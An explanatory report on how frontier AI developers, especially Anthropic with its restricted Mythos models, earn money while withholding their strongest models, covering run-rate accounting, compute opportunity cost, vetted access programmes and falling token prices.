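# How frontier AI developers earn money when their most capable models are withheld from general sale

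## How frontier developers earn money and what it means to withhold a model

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Leading developers include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money mainly by charging people and businesses to use their models, and they have usually put new models on sale to everyone. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, because it judged that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a public release too risky.

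A withheld model, such as Mythos Preview, is a finished model that its developer does not offer to the general public, though the developer may sell it to a few customers. A developer sells a generally available model to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms and pays the listed price. How much of its normal income a developer loses by withholding a model depends on what that income consists of.

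### Subscriptions, seats and tokens

Individuals pay a monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies buy seats, which are employee accounts sold at a fixed price per person. Businesses that want a model inside their own products use the API, which lets their software call the model, and pay for what they use. A shop might send each customer's question to Claude through the API and show the answer on its website.

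Developers charge for API use by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. They set one price per million tokens that the customer sends to the model and a higher price per million tokens that the model writes. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale in the second half of 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. At those prices, a request with 20,000 tokens of program code and a reply of 2,000 tokens costs 20 cents for the input and 10 cents for the output. An AI agent, a program that works through a task by calling the model repeatedly, might make 300 such calls in an afternoon, which would cost $90. Much of each call repeats text that the model has already processed, and Anthropic cut its price for that text by 75% when it released Fable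 5.1.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, groups subscriptions, seats and API use as "selling access". He excludes advertising, fees for helping customers install AI systems, charges for a completed piece of work, licences for intellectual property, and income from products or companies that AI-assisted discoveries make possible. The distinction helps in judging the effect of withholding a model, because a developer can change its customers and prices considerably and still be selling access.

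OpenAI and Anthropic depend on different sources of revenue. Of Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, about $3.8 billion, or more than four fifths, came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million came from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's draft share prospectus. Anthropic expects usage to keep supplying the great majority of its revenue. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company has never sold an advertisement. OpenAI has a much larger consumer business and also sells advertising. In March 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million paying subscribers, while enterprise customers supplied more than 40% of revenue, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Withholding a model that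 appeals mostly to programmers and large companies would probably cost Anthropic a greater share of its sales than it would cost OpenAI.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through other companies' cloud marketplaces. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to businesses and run online marketplaces where those businesses can also buy Claude. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), drawing on a draft prospectus obtained by Reuters, puts the share sold through Amazon and Google at 47% of 2025 revenue, or about $2.16 billion, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. By Reuters' estimate, the two companies took about $351 million in fees, roughly 16% of what customers spent this way. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

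Anthropic pays these fees for access to the cloud providers' large sales networks, which it told investors give it a presence among existing business customers that no single organisation could easily build alone. The arrangement is awkward in some ways because Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. They can see its prices and commercial terms. They also collect payments from customers, and 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025 was due to come through them.

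A cloud marketplace is most valuable for a product that thousands of companies may buy without much discussion. Its reach matters less for a model with a few dozen approved customers, because the developer has to check each buyer anyway.

### How much they earn, and how they count it

Both companies publicise run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI's stood at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about where it had been two months earlier, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the formula from the company's prospectus:

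run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the first term projects the latest four weeks over a whole year. For a fast-growing company, this gives a much higher figure than the accounts do. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion. Four such quarters would make about $67.8 billion, some $13 billion less than the run rate. Most of the gap arises because the quarter covers July to September, whereas the run rate reflects October. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose by about 14% in that month.

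The figure can fall just as fast. Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply, that holidays can affect the figure, and that it may include money from customers the company later finds have broken its usage policies. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar method, in which the company adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage.

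Marketplace sales make the comparison harder. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $16. Anthropic counts gross, so it records $100 of revenue and enters the $16 as an expense. A company that counts net would record $84. OpenAI counts net for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Under accounting rules, the method depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale, meaning the one that controls the relationship with the client and is responsible for delivery. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about this. OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters reporting cited by 龙. Anthropic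 replied that it follows established standards and is the principal in these transactions.

A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would lower its revenue figure by about 6% to 10%. The $351 million in fees for 2025 falls within that range, at just under 8% of that year's revenue. Applying the same reduction to the October run rate leaves Anthropic with about $73 billion to $76 billion, still far ahead of OpenAI. Investors watch these figures closely, and AI shares fell in October 2026 after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than they had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

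### Why the newest model is normally on sale

Developers can quickly lose revenue from customers who pay by the token. 龙 reports that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and may cut or stop their spending at any time, and that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue. Moving to a competitor is often easy. Some businesses use routing services that send each request to whichever developer's model suits it. Forlini cites data from one such service, OpenRouter, showing that Google's newest model was gaining market share within days of its release in late November 2026.

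A developer in this position has strong reasons to sell its best model quickly. It has paid for the training before the first sale, and the model commands a good price only until a rival offers something as capable. OpenAI's recent trouble gives some idea of what happens when a new model fails to increase spending. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed the company's flat run rate at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, its latest model, and said that revenue was about 20% below internal expectations. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. This evidence comes from anonymous insiders and concerns a model that disappointed some buyers, rather than one that nobody could buy. But customers who want something better than the previous model are in much the same position in both cases.

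This is the basis for the claim that a developer that withholds its strongest model must find other revenue. The claim may mean only that the developer has to sell access to other customers or at other prices, for example to a few hundred banks and software makers instead of to everyone. That would require a new sales department and perhaps a new price list. Or it may mean that the developer has to earn a different kind of income, of the sort that Peterson places outside selling access. For example, a drug company could pay the developer a royalty on a medicine that its model helped to discover, or the developer could own part of the business that sells the medicine. This would turn a software supplier into something closer to an investor or a pharmaceutical company.

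Even the modest version needs qualifying, because a developer that withholds one model can still sell its others. Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*), and has since grown to well over twice that. This growth is not conclusive, because from June Anthropic also had a filtered version of its strongest model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale.

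A model may also be too expensive to sell widely. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but thought that a shortage of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that run models, also played a part. He thought Anthropic probably could not have served Mythos Preview at scale, though he was inferring this from hints about the model's size. If he was right, Anthropic could never have earned some of the income it appeared to forgo in April.

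### Four forms of withholding

The simplest way to withhold a finished model is to delay its release for some weeks or months. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to generate convincing fake text. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its language models, so the staged release cost it no sales and is a poor guide to what a delay costs a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Delay now carries a commercial risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rumoured for release in summer 2026, and the company paused some work on its models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 first, which one investor called "quite a flex", as Axios reported.

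Under vetted access, the developer sells the model only to organisations or people whose identity and purpose it or a government has approved. Anthropic began this way with Mythos Preview, through the invitation-only Project Glasswing. Security teams and life-science researchers can now apply through two verification programmes, and Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers pay by the token at a listed price, much as they do for any other model. Vetted access is still selling access in Peterson's sense, with fewer buyers. OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar limited rollout for a cybersecurity product in April 2026, and it now names its security products as a major line of business.

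A developer can also sell everyone a safeguarded version of a restricted model, which has the same underlying capability but adds filters that block or divert dangerous requests. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, and for most work the filters make little difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards were triggered. In this case, the company withholds a set of abilities from the public, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. The same verification programmes can also unlock advanced abilities in some of its ordinary models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the distinction between restricted and generally available models is less sharp than it was in April.

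In the last form of withholding, the developer sells no access on any terms and runs the model on its own computers for its own purposes, such as research or writing software. The far-reaching version of the claim follows directly only in this case, because the developer can profit only from what the model helps it make, such as a better model for later sale, finished work for a client or a share in a discovery.

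The table lists GPT-2 and successive generations of Anthropic's Mythos models and their safeguarded versions. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, shown as input/output.

| Date | Model | Who could buy it | Listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | Nobody; OpenAI published it in stages, smallest version first | None; free to download |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations, by invitation | Early estimates: about five times the price of Claude Opus |
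| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable 5: any customer. Mythos 5: a small group of vetted partners | Fable 5: $10/$50 |
| Second half of 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1: any customer. Mythos 5.1: a small set of vetted organisations | Fable 5.1: $10/$50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: any customer. Mythos 5.2: vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | Mythos 5.2: $8/$40 |

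In early December 2026, Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted organisations, at a lower price per token than the public paid for Fable 5.1 on its release. A faster mode cost twice as much, at $16/$80. Security teams could still apply for Mythos 5.1. Vetted organisations have not always kept their access. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 even from its approved partners. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

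## What a developer gives up by withholding a model

The income a developer gives up by withholding a model depends on whether it has idle chips. If it does, it loses the revenue that the model would have brought in. If all its chips are busy, it can serve the new model only by taking chips away from other work, usually from the older models it already sells. Withholding the new model then costs it the difference between what those chips would earn running the new model and what they earn now, which may be large, small or even negative.

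Economists call the value of the next best use of a resource its opportunity cost. For an AI developer, the resource may be its compute or the time during which it has the best model. Compute is easier to quantify.

### Revenue per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Its earnings depend on how many tokens the chip can process in that time and on the price of each token. Larger models usually need more computation per token, so a chip gets through fewer of them. Suppose that a new model sells for P times the old model's price per token and needs C times the compute per token. Then:

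revenue per chip-hour from the new model = (P ÷ C) × revenue per chip-hour from the old model

If P equals C, a chip earns the same whichever model it runs. If P is smaller than C, every chip that the developer moves to the new model earns less than it did before. Withholding therefore costs nothing in the short run when the price ratio of the new model to the old one is no higher than their compute ratio. If the price ratio is higher, the developer loses part of what the capacity could have earned:

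share lost = 1 − (C ÷ P)

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for approved partners, five times the price of Claude Opus, the company's best generally available model at the time. Suppose one chip-hour yields a million output tokens of Opus, which sell for $25. If Mythos Preview needs five times the compute per token, the same chip-hour yields 200,000 tokens, which also sell for $25, so Anthropic loses nothing by using the chip for Opus. If Mythos Preview needs only twice the compute, the chip-hour yields 500,000 tokens, which sell for $62.50. Anthropic then loses $37.50 by using the chip for Opus, or 60% of what the chip-hour could earn.

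| Compute per token, relative to Opus | Revenue per chip-hour from Mythos Preview | Revenue per chip-hour from Opus | Loss from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $62.50 | $25 | $37.50 (60%) |
| 3 times | $41.67 | $25 | $16.67 (40%) |
| 5 times | $25 | $25 | None |
| 10 times | $12.50 | $25 | None; selling Mythos Preview would lose $12.50 |

Only the prices in this example are public. The million tokens per chip-hour is a round number that does not affect the percentages. The compute ratios are assumptions, because Anthropic has not published the actual ratio. The example also assumes that every chip is busy and that enough customers would pay the listed price. Counting input tokens would not change the result, because the withheld model's input price is also five times Opus's.

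The compute ratio can change while a developer waits. A very large model has to run across many chips at once, and newer machines that link more chips closely together lose less time passing data between them. Engineers also find ways to run a given model with less computation. In draft blog posts that leaked in March 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*.

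Later prices fit that plan. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June at $10/$50, only twice the price of Opus 4.8. At twice the price, a chip moved from Opus to Fable 5 earns as much as before only if Fable 5 needs no more than twice the compute. If it needed five times as much, the chip would earn 60% less. The price alone does not show whether Anthropic made the model much cheaper to run, acquired enough chips that Fable 5 took few away from Opus, or accepted lower revenue per chip to keep customers.

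### Scarce compute

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made the general argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He begins with marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit of a product. A factory needs more raw material for each extra item, and it stops producing if the price falls below its marginal cost. AI developers have no raw material to buy, and the electricity for a chip costs a fraction of what the chip does. Once they have paid for the chips, they will run them all the time, so the important decision is what to run on them.

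Thompson's example is Microsoft, which rents out computing power through its Azure cloud service. Azure grew more slowly than analysts had expected, although customers wanted more capacity than they got. Microsoft had given many of its new chips to its own software products and its researchers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the chips that arrived over two quarters. Microsoft preferred its own products because they had higher profit margins and brought in more money from each customer over time.

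According to Thompson, Anthropic faced a similar choice in April. It was already short of compute for its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had become worse, allegedly because the company was economising. Offering Mythos Preview to everyone would have deepened the shortage. He thought subscriptions were a particular problem because subscribers do not pay by usage. In the rule's terms, a subscriber who would have kept the same plan anyway has a price ratio of one. Each task they move from Opus to Mythos Preview takes more compute and brings in no more money. A few large companies that pay by the token are much better customers for such a model. Thompson also thought that a restricted release would help Anthropic keep its prices up, because rivals could not distil the model by training a cheaper one on its outputs.

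According to Thompson, Anthropic could have served Mythos Preview widely at the expense of other customers. Richard Whaling goes further and suspects that the company lacked the chips to do so. If he is right, Anthropic gave up only what it could have earned by selling a limited quantity to the highest bidders.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave some support to both men in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic had planned for its compute to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace equal to about eightyfold growth over a year. Amodei said that Anthropic had not bought too little compute by any reasonable standard, because a company that prepares for eightyfold growth and gets tenfold growth has eight times too much. But he accepted that demand had exceeded the plan,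 and said that getting more compute "might just take a month or two".

After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI told investors that its faster building programme gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report that Thompson quotes. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, because critics had called the programme too costly. Thompson expected Anthropic to pay a high price for compute to relieve its shortage. Anthropic did so in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

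### Costs that grow with time

If a developer can rent enough chips to serve everyone who wants its older models, adding chips for the new model takes no capacity from the older ones. Withholding the new model then costs the developer all of that model's revenue, minus the rent for the chips that would have served it. The rule therefore applies only while the supply of chips is fixed, a period of weeks or months that may be short by Amodei's estimate.

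A developer's technical lead also runs out whether or not it sells the model. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. That implies a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months from the announcement on April 7. Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9, so the nine weeks of withholding used up about a seventh to a quarter of the lead. Those weeks came at the start, when customers had the fewest alternatives and Anthropic could probably have charged the most.

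Customers may leave while a developer withholds its best model. When Chang suggested that a programmer could switch from Claude to a competitor in an afternoon, Amodei replied that model quality mattered most and that Anthropic had never relied on customers staying put. On that view, a developer can withhold its best model without losing customers only while its second-best model compares well with what rivals sell. Anthropic seems to have been in that position in the spring of 2026. A developer whose second-best model had fallen behind would lose some of its existing revenue as well as the revenue it hoped to earn from the new model.

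A calculation of revenue per chip-hour leaves out these longer-term losses, all of which grow the longer the developer waits. It also assumes that the next best use of a chip is serving an older model. If researchers could use the chip to train a better model instead, it has a value that isn't reflected in list prices.

### Danger, scarcity or marketing

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because it feared how attackers would use the model's ability to find security flaws. The model had found thousands of serious ones in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to sell models of the same class widely once it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

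If the developer withheld the model because it was dangerous, sales should resume once the safeguards are good enough, with continued restrictions on any abilities the safeguards don't cover. If the reason was a shortage of compute, sales should resume when more chips arrive or the model becomes cheaper to run, and the general version should need no special filters. If the aim was publicity, the developer can be expected to release the model once it has attracted enough attention, perhaps around a share sale, and to withhold later models in the same way.

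Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, holds the last of these views. He summed up the pattern in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release". By his account, Anthropic alarmed the press and the government, its valuation rose sharply, and two months later it added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. He noted that companies had just begun to limit their spending on tokens. He also pointed to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, because several people behind that decision, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic.

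The events of June fit all three explanations. Fable 5 had new filters, cost far less than Mythos Preview, and appeared just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a share sale. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in its guardrails. But a week earlier, on June 2, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for general access to Mythos-level capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either.

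The two statements are plausibly consistent. In June, Anthropic said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask a model for much the same things. Fable 5 avoided some of that difficulty by using blunt filters. Opus 4.8 instead answered most requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Penn conceded that the filters might at first block some harmless requests too. The company could therefore sell most of the model's abilities without solving how to sell its cyber skills safely. Still, the June 2 post gave customers no hint that such a product was a week away, and a sceptic may fairly ask how much the commercial timetable influenced the decision.

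Anthropic's choice of customers is better evidence of why it withheld the model than the date is. A company that is merely short of chips can raise its price, limit each customer's usage or keep a waiting list, without checking who the customers are. Anthropic selected organisations that maintain important software and gave them up to $100 million in free usage, which would be a strange way to use scarce compute if the aim was revenue. On June 2 it extended access to about 150 more organisations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, and required each to meet its security standards.

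A shortage of chips cannot explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2, because the two share one underlying model and a token from either should take about the same compute. The leaked drafts make it quite likely that a shortage was part of the reason no version was on general sale between April and June. But the evidence for that period is mixed, since Anthropic also wrote in the drafts that the model was far ahead of others in cyber capabilities and planned to start with customers who would test those capabilities.

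Marcus is right that Anthropic benefited from the attention. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan in April that Project Glasswing was good brand-building and "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". The company's valuation rose from about $380 billion at that time to $965 billion by June 1, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But revenue was also rising very fast, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to pay more. The release in June is weak evidence of a stunt, because a company that sincerely thought its model was dangerous would also sell it once it trusted the safeguards. Thompson called Anthropic's style of announcement "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf, but he also reminded readers that the wolf does come in the story, and he supported using Mythos Preview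 to find and fix bugs.

The danger of Mythos Preview seems to best explain whom Anthropic sold to and what it still restricts, while scarce compute probably affected the price and the length of the initial delay. The two motives also reinforced each other. If Mythos Preview needed nearly five times the compute of Opus, caution cost Anthropic very little in the short run. Its conduct in April is therefore a poor guide to what it, or any other developer, would do when caution is expensive.

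### Revenue while Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $9 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It rose from $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion in late May, SiliconANGLE reported. At that point the public still could not buy any model of Mythos Preview's class.

The quarterly accounts are a firmer basis for comparison. Anthropic added its third-quarter accounts to its share prospectus in an amended filing on November 2. Rijo gives revenue of $11,555 million for the second quarter and $16,286 million for the first half, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter. This matches the $4.73 billion in investor documents that Fortune (2026) reported on in August.

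| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Anthropic's strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4,731 million | Not given | Not yet announced |
| April to June | $11,555 million | 144% | Withheld until June 9, when Fable 5 went on sale |
| July to September | $16,956 million | 47% | On general sale in a safeguarded version |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter in which it withheld its best model for nine weeks. Fable 5 could have added revenue in at most the last 22 days of that quarter, so nearly all the growth came from other models. Withholding Mythos Preview may still have slowed growth, depending on what Anthropic would have earned if it had put the model on general sale in April.

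The possible loss can be estimated roughly from Anthropic's revenue. If its second-quarter revenue came in evenly, Anthropic earned about $8.0 billion in the 63 days from April 7 to June 9. If it could have moved a fifth of the compute behind those sales to Mythos Preview, a share invented for this example, it would have given up about $1.6 billion from other models. At Mythos Preview's listed price, the same chips would have earned $4.0 billion if the model needed twice as much compute as Opus, so withholding it cost $2.4 billion. If it needed five times as much, withholding it cost nothing. Customers also might not have bought so much at $125 per million output tokens. But a loss of $2.4 billion would be easy to overlook in a quarter when revenue rose by $6.8 billion.

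The growth had also begun before the announcement. Nolan reported that the run rate rose by 58% in March alone, which implies an increase of about $11 billion. Over the roughly seven weeks from early April to late May, it rose by at least $17 billion, or roughly $10 billion a month. The pace therefore hardly changed in dollars and fell in percentage terms. A company that sells as much as its chips allow and adds chips at a steady rate would grow steadily in dollars, but two intervals are too few to establish that the growth was steady.

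Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was also about $650 million above the company's forecast, which The Next Web reported at the start of June as $10.9 billion. The comparison has limited value because the forecast presumably allowed for the restriction. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, according to the summary published with the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, which doesn't include an amount. He had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but his statement is at least some evidence against the idea that the restriction did no commercial harm.

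The effect of a single decision is hard to infer from the timing of growth. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, after Fable 5 went on sale, but there are explanations other than the decision to sell its best model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, users' dislike of some recent Opus models, and problems with Fable's data-retention terms. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about another $600 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used the models just as much at the higher prices.

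## Selling the restricted model to vetted customers

During the weeks when the public could buy only its older models, Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to a small group of approved customers through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. Glasswing has since grown into a permanent system of applications and checks, and the price of the restricted model has fallen by about two thirds. Income from such sales depends on how many buyers a developer approves and how much work they have for the model.

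### Who joined Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners in April. They were Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Linux operating system and other shared software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Digital Today reported that the US government was among the first 50 or so partners.

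The 150 or so organisations that joined in June were based in over 15 countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* report that they came from countries friendly to the United States, such as Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

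Partners use the model for defensive work. At first they mainly scanned their own code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. By June, many also used it to write patches for these flaws and to check new software before release. Anthropic suggested further uses, including simulated attacks and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. These later uses are commercially more promising than scanning existing code, because a company may scan its old code only once or twice but has to check new code for as long as it writes software.

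### Credits and falling prices

Partners would pay the $25/$125 price of Mythos Preview only after using up Anthropic's credits, worth up to $100 million. How far the credits went depends on the mix of tokens. If partners sent the model four tokens for every token it wrote, the average price was:

(4 × $25 + 1 × $125) ÷ 5 = $45 per million tokens

At that price, $100 million in credits buys about 2.2 trillion tokens. Split equally, the credits would have given each of the first 50 partners $2 million, or each of 200 partners $500,000. The credits would last longer on scans that read a lot of code and write a short report, because the average price per token would be lower.

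The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. If Mythos Preview needed three times the compute of Opus, Anthropic would have earned only $60 million by using the same chips to serve Opus customers instead of providing $100 million worth of Mythos Preview. Even the full $100 million was less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

The listed price has since fallen twice. The table again assumes four input tokens per output token.

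| Model | Date | Listed price | Average price per million tokens | Tokens that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25/$125 | $45.00 | 2.2 trillion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10/$50 | $18.00 | 5.6 trillion |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8/$40 | $14.40 | 6.9 trillion |

Work that cost a partner $100 in April costs $32 at the latest price, so Anthropic has to sell about three times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Anthropic also seems to charge nothing extra for removing the filters, although a company would normally charge more when its customers cannot easily buy something similar elsewhere.

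There are several possible reasons for the lower price. The model may have become cheaper to run, OpenAI was offering security teams a competing product, and a high price would have kept out some of the defenders Anthropic said it wanted to help. Anthropic's revenue from vetted customers now depends on sales volume.

### Who pays for critical institutions

A critical institution is an organisation whose failure would harm many others, such as a bank, a power grid operator or a hospital system. Large banks and technology companies can pay for tokens once their credits run out. Governments are users too, and Anthropic did not list separate Glasswing prices for public and private participants.

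Some institutions can also buy the model's work without direct access to the model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. They pay the standard token rates, with no additional fee. The user selects the code to scan and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a proposed fix, but cannot give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this makes misuse much less likely, because an attacker cannot steer the model towards writing an attack. Anthropic was also working with security firms to build Mythos into their products. A hospital could then buy protection from its usual supplier, which would pay Anthropic for the tokens.

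Anthropic often pays when an institution has little money. In April it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and modify, and volunteers maintain much of it. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure it. The credits could buy about 1.9 trillion Mythos 5 tokens, nearly as many as the original $100 million bought in April. In October the company began offering open-source projects free regular security scans.

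In October, Anthropic also launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). It said these defenders had faced "severe resource shortages". The on-site engineers make the program more expensive to provide than tokens alone.

Anthropic chose its partners by how much harm an attack on them would do, which is a poor guide to how much they can pay. Much of the benefit of securing a water utility goes to the households that would otherwise lose their supply, so the utility will tend to spend less on security than the protection is worth to everyone. The problem is worse for a volunteer who maintains free software, because the companies that depend on it may pay nothing. Apple and JPMorganChase can easily afford the model, but they are not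 typical of the organisations that most need help.

### Applying for access to the cyber models

In October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing and an older scheme for security professionals into one programme with three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Customers apply to the Cyber Verification Program instead of waiting for an invitation. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels.

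| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business records, a description of the work, secure logins | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by simulating attacks | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, controls on devices and networks | 75 users |
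| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | An in-depth review together with the US government | 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Identity, level of risk and intended use | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | OpenAI's review of the organisation and its work | GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval |

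All three of Anthropic's access levels include Mythos 5.2, but they differ in how many kinds of security work the filters allow. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real, while Red Team Access also covers writing the code for a simulated attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but those reviews have been taking longer because of high demand, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

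An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can therefore apply to use a class of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. Pro subscribers have to buy extra usage for it. Customers on the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models.

The rules on resale are stricter. Approval normally covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and its staff must review the results before the client receives them. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but it does not yet allow products that let users instruct the model.

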